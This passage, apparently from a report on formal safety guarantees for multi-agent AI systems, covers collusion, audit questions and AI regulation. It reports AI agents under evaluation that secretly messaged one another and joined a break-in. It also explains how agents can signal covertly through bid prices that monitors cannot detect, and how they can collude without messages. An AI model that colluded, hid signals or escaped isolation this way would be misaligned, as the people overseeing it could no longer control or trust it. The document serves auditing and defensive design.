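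Still, the study illustrates how easily a company could mistakenly assume that an agent with a good record among copies of itself will also keep the rules when other agents break them. The record supports only a contract of the form "it keeps the rules if the others do". A bound that rests on permissions avoids this weakness, because permissions limit the agents whether or not they try to comply.

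### Isolation as an assumption

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents should have been unable to communicate with one another. In its August report, the research organisation METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents later joined the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so these counts may be incomplete.

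A proof that assumes isolation treats 1,200 agents as 1,200 separate systems. If the agents can communicate, they form a single system that the proof does not cover. Isolation cannot be checked from the proof itself, so it has to be verified separately, using evidence from the network and the tools that the agents share.

### Hidden signalling

Even if the company could block every unofficial channel between suppliers' agents, the official ones would remain. An agent can send a message through any choice that the rules leave open and another agent can observe.

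In the purchasing department, the published price of each order is such a choice, because a supplier's bid can determine it. If prices can be anything from €80 to €120 in whole cents, each price has 4,001 possible values and can carry about 12 bits of information. Allowing only multiples of €5 leaves nine values, or about 3 bits, but a supplier needs only one bit to tell a partner whose turn it is to win. With the coarser prices, an honest supplier whose cost is €91 has to bid €95, so the company may pay up to €4 more than Bound 3 allows.

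A monitor cannot tell from the bids alone whether agents are signalling to each other. A bid of €110 could be an honest cost, a signal or both, and the agents may share a code that appears in no log. A proof can limit how much information a known channel carries, but that limit can be zero only if the agents have no free choices that other agents can see. An auction cannot remove all such choices, because suppliers must be able to choose their bids.

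Proving that agents exchange no signals would not rule out collusion. In the market experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, the agents divided the products between them without exchanging messages. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that identifying a manipulating coalition of three or more agents is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Guo's detection program was right 94.2% of the time on standard test games, but the thesis recommends preventing larger coalitions by separating duties instead of relying on detection.

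### A theorem that combines two guarantees

The same thesis contains a rare formal result about combining mechanism design with verification. It models a market in which clients give tasks to agents. An agent may lie about its competence to get better tasks, which a suitable mechanism discourages. It may also secretly run a cheaper computation than the client paid for, which a cryptographic proof reveals.

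Guo's Welfare Composition Theorem says that with both protections, the expected loss of total value is at most proportional to

(ε + e^(−κ)) × V

Here ε is an upper bound on the probability that an agent misreports despite the mechanism, κ is the strength of the cryptography, and V is the highest value of any task. At the usual κ = 128, the second term is negligible. Without verification, the worst-case loss grows with the number of tasks.

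The theorem makes several assumptions that the purchasing department does not meet:

- **The market operates only once.** The department's suppliers bid on thousands of orders and can reward or punish one another later.
- **Every computation comes with a cryptographic proof.** Outside suppliers do not provide these, and Guo estimates that a ten-second computation would take about 22 minutes with one.
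- **Misreporting and forged proofs are independent failures.** The thesis justifies this with an idealised hash function called a random oracle. Real hash functions only approximate it, though Guo calculates that the difference is negligible.
- **Losses are amounts of money that simply add up.** A missing human signature is not a loss of this kind.

Other deployments would rarely meet the first two assumptions either. A cryptographic proof shows that a particular model produced an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.

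The proof also supports a weaker bound than the formula suggests, because it derives a term of *n* × ε, where *n* is the number of agents, and then treats *n* as a constant. With three agents and Guo's example ε of 0.16 for GPT-4, that term is 48% of V. It grows with the number of agents, as Guo says the loss does without a mechanism, so the proof supports verification more clearly than it supports the mechanism. Guo states that the theorem does not certify a deployed system. Guo also considers six ways of combining results from the thesis's different areas, proves one, reports obstacles to another and leaves four open.

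### Making the assumptions true, or doing without them

A company can make a combined proof more reliable by simplifying the deployment so that the proof's assumptions are easier to check. The most direct way is to close channels the workflow doesn't need. The department's three suppliers, buyer, approver and payer form 15 pairs, and the workflow needs only eight: each supplier with the buyer and the approver, the buyer with the approver, and the approver with the payer. The company can close four of the other seven by blocking the payer's contact with the buyer and the suppliers. It has no control over the remaining three, which connect the suppliers with one another.

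Smaller groups reduce the number of channels and the possible damage. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs, while 200 groups of six have 3,000 in total. The separation between groups is an assumption, so each group should also have its own budget in the payment tool. If a group has €50,000 to spend, it cannot lose more than that even if all its agents collude.

Fixed membership ensures that the proof covers the same agents that are deployed. The company could admit new agents only on set dates, after rechecking the contracts that they affect. The delay is a drawback in an auction, where an additional honest supplier limits what a coalition can charge. As a compromise, the company could let a newcomer bid immediately but give it no other permissions until the check is complete.

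Engineers can leave the deployment unchanged and make the proof more conservative by assuming that every agent can talk to every other, that all of them may act as one coalition, and that rules disappear in every handover. A conclusion that holds under these assumptions does not depend on agents being isolated or well behaved. The order-total version of Bound 1 still holds if the payment tool is the only way for money to leave the account and agents cannot forge or alter its records. Bound 2 does not hold, because an approver that cooperates with the buyer may clear any error. The company therefore has to count wrong payments in the department as a whole. Bound 3 fails if the suppliers count as one coalition, leaving only the price limit that the company announced before the auction.

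## Judging a claimed guarantee and keeping it valid

Suppose a vendor sells the constructed purchasing department and advertises it as "provably safe". An auditor judging this claim should establish what the vendor is claiming, and under what conditions, before examining the proof, because even a flawless proof can be about the wrong thing.

### What to ask, and in what order

The auditor should first ask which bound the vendor has proved, because calling a system "safe" does not specify one. The vendor may have proved only that no single payment above €10,000 goes out unsigned, which still allows two unsigned payments of €9,000. The auditor should ask for the formula and a list of cases it allows and cases it rules out, and have someone who knows the business judge those cases.

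Next, the auditor should ask which system and period the claim covers. A usable answer lists the language models with their versions, the agents, their tools and permissions, and the dates. The period is especially important for rates. A department that runs exactly at the limit of Bound 2 makes one wrong payment a month on average. Its chance of processing a year's 120,000 orders without a wrong payment is about 1 in 160,000, so a buyer who takes "safe" to mean "no wrong payments" would almost certainly be wrong.

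Next, the auditor should ask who can make each assumption true and how anyone would notice if it became false. If the auditor is 99% sure of each of ten assumptions, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. If one is false, the department might still stay within the bound, but the proof would no longer be a reason to expect it.

The auditor also needs to know who checked the claim. Anyone with the files can rerun the model checker, but only someone with access to the deployment can tell whether the files describe the software in use. The auditor can also test the system model by breaking it on purpose. If the auditor removes the step that checks a signature and marks it as used at the same moment, the checker should find the path in which two payer agents use one signature. If it still finds no violation, either the system model or the formula leaves out something essential.

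The last question is what happens when an assumption fails. Some failures have a planned response, such as stopping payments while the shared record is unavailable. For unforeseen failures, the company needs a separate limit, such as an instruction to its bank to let no more than €50,000 leave the account in a day. Deposits and insurance can repay some of the loss. The vendor should also be able to name the person with the authority to switch the agents off.

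### The safety case

Engineers in safety-critical industries organise such answers in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this practice to the developers of the most advanced AI systems but leaves out companies that build products on those systems. The purchasing company is one of these, but it can use the same form of argument.

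A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence a reader can inspect. For Bound 1, the company has to show that the formula expresses what management wants, that the payment tool satisfies the formula, that money can leave only through the tool, and that signatures are genuine. The model checker's confirmation supports only the claim about the tool. The other claims need different evidence, such as test cases approved by management, the agreement with the bank, and an inspection of who can create signatures. Listing the claims separately makes it easy to see if one has no evidence.

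Suppose the company has improved its approver agent since the earlier calculations, and has audited 30,000 orders without finding a wrong payment. With this and other invented evidence, its safety case might look like this:

| Bound | Method | Assumptions | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payments on an order never total more than €10,000 unless a human has signed for the total | Model check of the payment tool that enforces the rule | Money leaves only through the tool; nobody can forge signatures or alter the payment record; the system model matches the software | The checker's confirmation, which the auditor has reproduced; a bank agreement that rules out direct debits; an inspection of access rights | An overlooked route out of the account |
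| 2. At most one order in 10,000 ends in a wrong payment | Counting failures in the live department | Orders are independent; the audit finds every wrong payment; agents and suppliers stay the same | 30,000 audited orders without a failure | A department over the limit could have produced this record by luck, with a chance of just under 5% |
| 3. The price never exceeds the second-lowest true cost | Second-price auction | Each supplier agent seeks its own firm's profit, understands the rules and acts alone | A machine-checked proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy; simulated auctions with similar agents | Secret coordination between suppliers |

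The case for Bound 1 is the strongest because its assumptions are about things the company can inspect and mostly controls, and because the payment tool blocks a violation before it happens.

Bound 2 depends on future orders resembling past ones, and the company may discover a wrong payment only weeks later. The number of clean orders needed also depends on what share of wrong payments the auditors catch. If they catch only four in five, 30,000 apparently clean orders support a rate of at most about 1 in 8,000, and the company would need about 37,500 such orders to support Bound 2.

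The case for Bound 3 is the weakest, even though it includes a machine-checked proof. Its main assumption is about the private conduct of other firms, and the company can't recognise a violation because it never learns the suppliers' true costs. Ten years of plausible prices would therefore be little evidence that the suppliers had acted alone. The company should drop Bound 3 from its safety case and claim only that it never pays more than the limit it announced before the auction, which the payment tool can enforce.

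### Events that void a guarantee

A safety case describes a deployment on a particular date. Some later changes remove the support for one bound but not another, so the company doesn't have to redo the whole case after every change.

| Event | Signals | What loses its support | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new language model behind an agent | A new version number in the logs; different results on a fixed set of test invoices | Bound 2, and the simulated auctions if a supplier made the change | The approver's miss rate on the buyer's errors, then a fresh count of live orders |
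| A new tool | A difference between the gateway's list of tools and the list in the system model | Bound 1 | The model check with the new tool included, along with anything the tool sets off |
| A new counterparty | A new entry in the supplier register; replies too fast for a human | Bounds 2 and 3 | The approver's miss rate on the newcomer's invoices; the newcomer's ties to other bidders |
| A new communication channel | Unexpected network traffic; an agent that uses information it had no approved way of getting | Bound 3, and every proof that assumes the agents are separate | The contracts between the parts, with the connected agents treated as one coalition |

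The proof for Bound 1 survives a new language model because the system model already lets each agent attempt any action.

An AI provider might update a language model without changing its name, and tests alone are a poor way to detect this. Suppose the company gives its approver 300 faulty invoices every week, and the approver normally misses 1 in 100. An alarm set at seven misses a week would go off by chance about once in 30 weeks. If an update doubled the miss rate, the alarm would go off in only about 39% of weeks, so the company could go a month with twice the expected number of wrong payments. It is safer to have the provider commit in writing to a fixed version and advance notice of any change.

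A counterparty can also start using an AI agent without a new entry appearing in the supplier register. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs every agent in a system because it built the system to deal with human suppliers or customers. When one of them starts using an agent, the system contains an agent that the company does not control. The company could write contracts that require suppliers to disclose their use of agents, but it would have trouble verifying their answers.

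To look for hidden channels, the company could give one agent an invented reference number and search the other agents' messages for it. OpenAI goes further, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from their closed environment or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These attempts can prove that the isolation has failed, but not that it is secure, because the models may have missed a way out.

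Rechecking Bound 2 requires a fresh count, which takes three months. During that period the company can leave the old approver in charge and run the new one on the same invoices without letting its decisions take effect. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, either people have to check the invoices themselves or management has to accept that Bound 2 is unsupported for now.

### What official guidance recommends

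The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, funded by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts deployments by the rules that all the interacting agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept a shared set of rules but each controls only its own agents. In "open environments", no central body governs the agents. The purchasing department is federated at best, and only if its suppliers have agreed to the auction rules.

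For each way agents can fail together, the report lists controls that prevent the failure or limit its consequences. It repeatedly recommends structured handoffs, in which an agent passes on a form with fixed fields instead of free text. In the report's example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the request had been a form, the departure field would have been empty and the agent would have asked for the airport.

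Other recommended controls include comparing the final result with the user's original request, using different language models for agents that check one another, and saving earlier states so the system can return to them. The report also describes assurance activities, which test whether the controls work.

Reid and colleagues prescribe none of these controls, because the right choice depends on the possible harm and the cost. A company therefore cannot "pass" the framework, which does not require a formal proof or a numerical risk bound.

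### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train "frontier models", meaning models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, any such company with annual revenue above $500 million, which the Act calls a "large frontier developer", must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the similar regimes in California and New York have no such requirement.

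The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

These provisions require neither a formal proof nor a limit on the probability of harm. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it lets developers choose their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities are dangerous. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This prohibition could apply to a frontier developer's claim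 that its model is "provably safe".

The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit from 2029 to register with the state. Auditors may not assess their own work and must keep their documentation for ten years. Their reports must describe what they did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence they received. For example, an auditor who confirmed a proof about a payment tool without seeing the bank agreement would have to disclose that.

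A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It can show that a company has a sound procedure for checking its payment rules without showing that the rules work. A draft of a companion law, the California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), defined the audit as a test of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety or reliability, but legislators replaced that definition. Under the final version, the state designates expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no company has to hire them. Neither law requires formal proof or a numerical bound.

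The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a bound. It will require providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose. However, the provider chooses the threshold, and the Act does not require a formal proof. Its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary purchasing.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce that risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one set of procedures to these models and those covered by California's frontier AI law.

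### Safety cases before further training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

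*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's review of safety cases is supposed to work. After a team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a problem emerges that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a prepared plan for pausing all the affected runs. The purchasing company could copy the dissenting report and the pause plan at little cost.

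By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls and that models have not attempted this during internal use. These claims are about how models behave, and the evidence will come from tests and records, so even a favourable result would not be a structural guarantee.

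The agreement with Apollo also limits what outsiders will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. An auditor who relies on such a report should therefore read its list of unanswered questions as closely as its conclusions.

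In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that OpenAI's safety cases would be enough, but expects them to be a large improvement if the company fully implements them. The post also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Such a body could fill a gap in AB 1405, which requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist.

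### Whether formal evidence helps the auditor

Supporters of formal evidence can argue that it makes oversight easier. To prove anything about the payment tool, the company has to write down its assumptions, but it can report test results without stating them. The auditor can rerun the proof instead of trusting the vendor, and can read a formula and a page of assumptions rather than thousands of conversations between agents.

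The opposing worry is that a proof makes weak assumptions look stronger than they are, especially to auditors and managers who cannot read temporal logic. A vendor can also prove whatever is easiest and let buyers assume that the rest holds too. The launch of AWS Greenlight illustrates the risk, since many buyers will have heard the chief executive's promise but not the caveat a colleague gave in an interview.

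Experience with verified programs partly supports both sides. Some of the MAGS programs passed a proof checker but failed security tests. But most of those failures came from gaps in the formal descriptions, which an auditor who knew what to look for could have found by reading the descriptions before anyone ran the programs.

California's legislators faced a similar choice over how much weight courts should give a certificate. Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its AI system, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. It seems right to treat a formal proof the same way, because the other side can then challenge its assumptions.

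The danger of false authority is greatest where a strong proof rests on a weak assumption, as with Bound 3. A company can reduce it by including the main assumption in the claim. For example, it could replace "Proven: suppliers bid honestly", which is easy to misunderstand, with "no supplier can gain by bidding dishonestly on its own", which prompts the buyer to ask about suppliers that work together. Researchers could test whether such wording is enough by giving two groups of auditors the same safety case with the same false assumption hidden in it, including a formal proof in only one version, and comparing how many in each group find the mistake.
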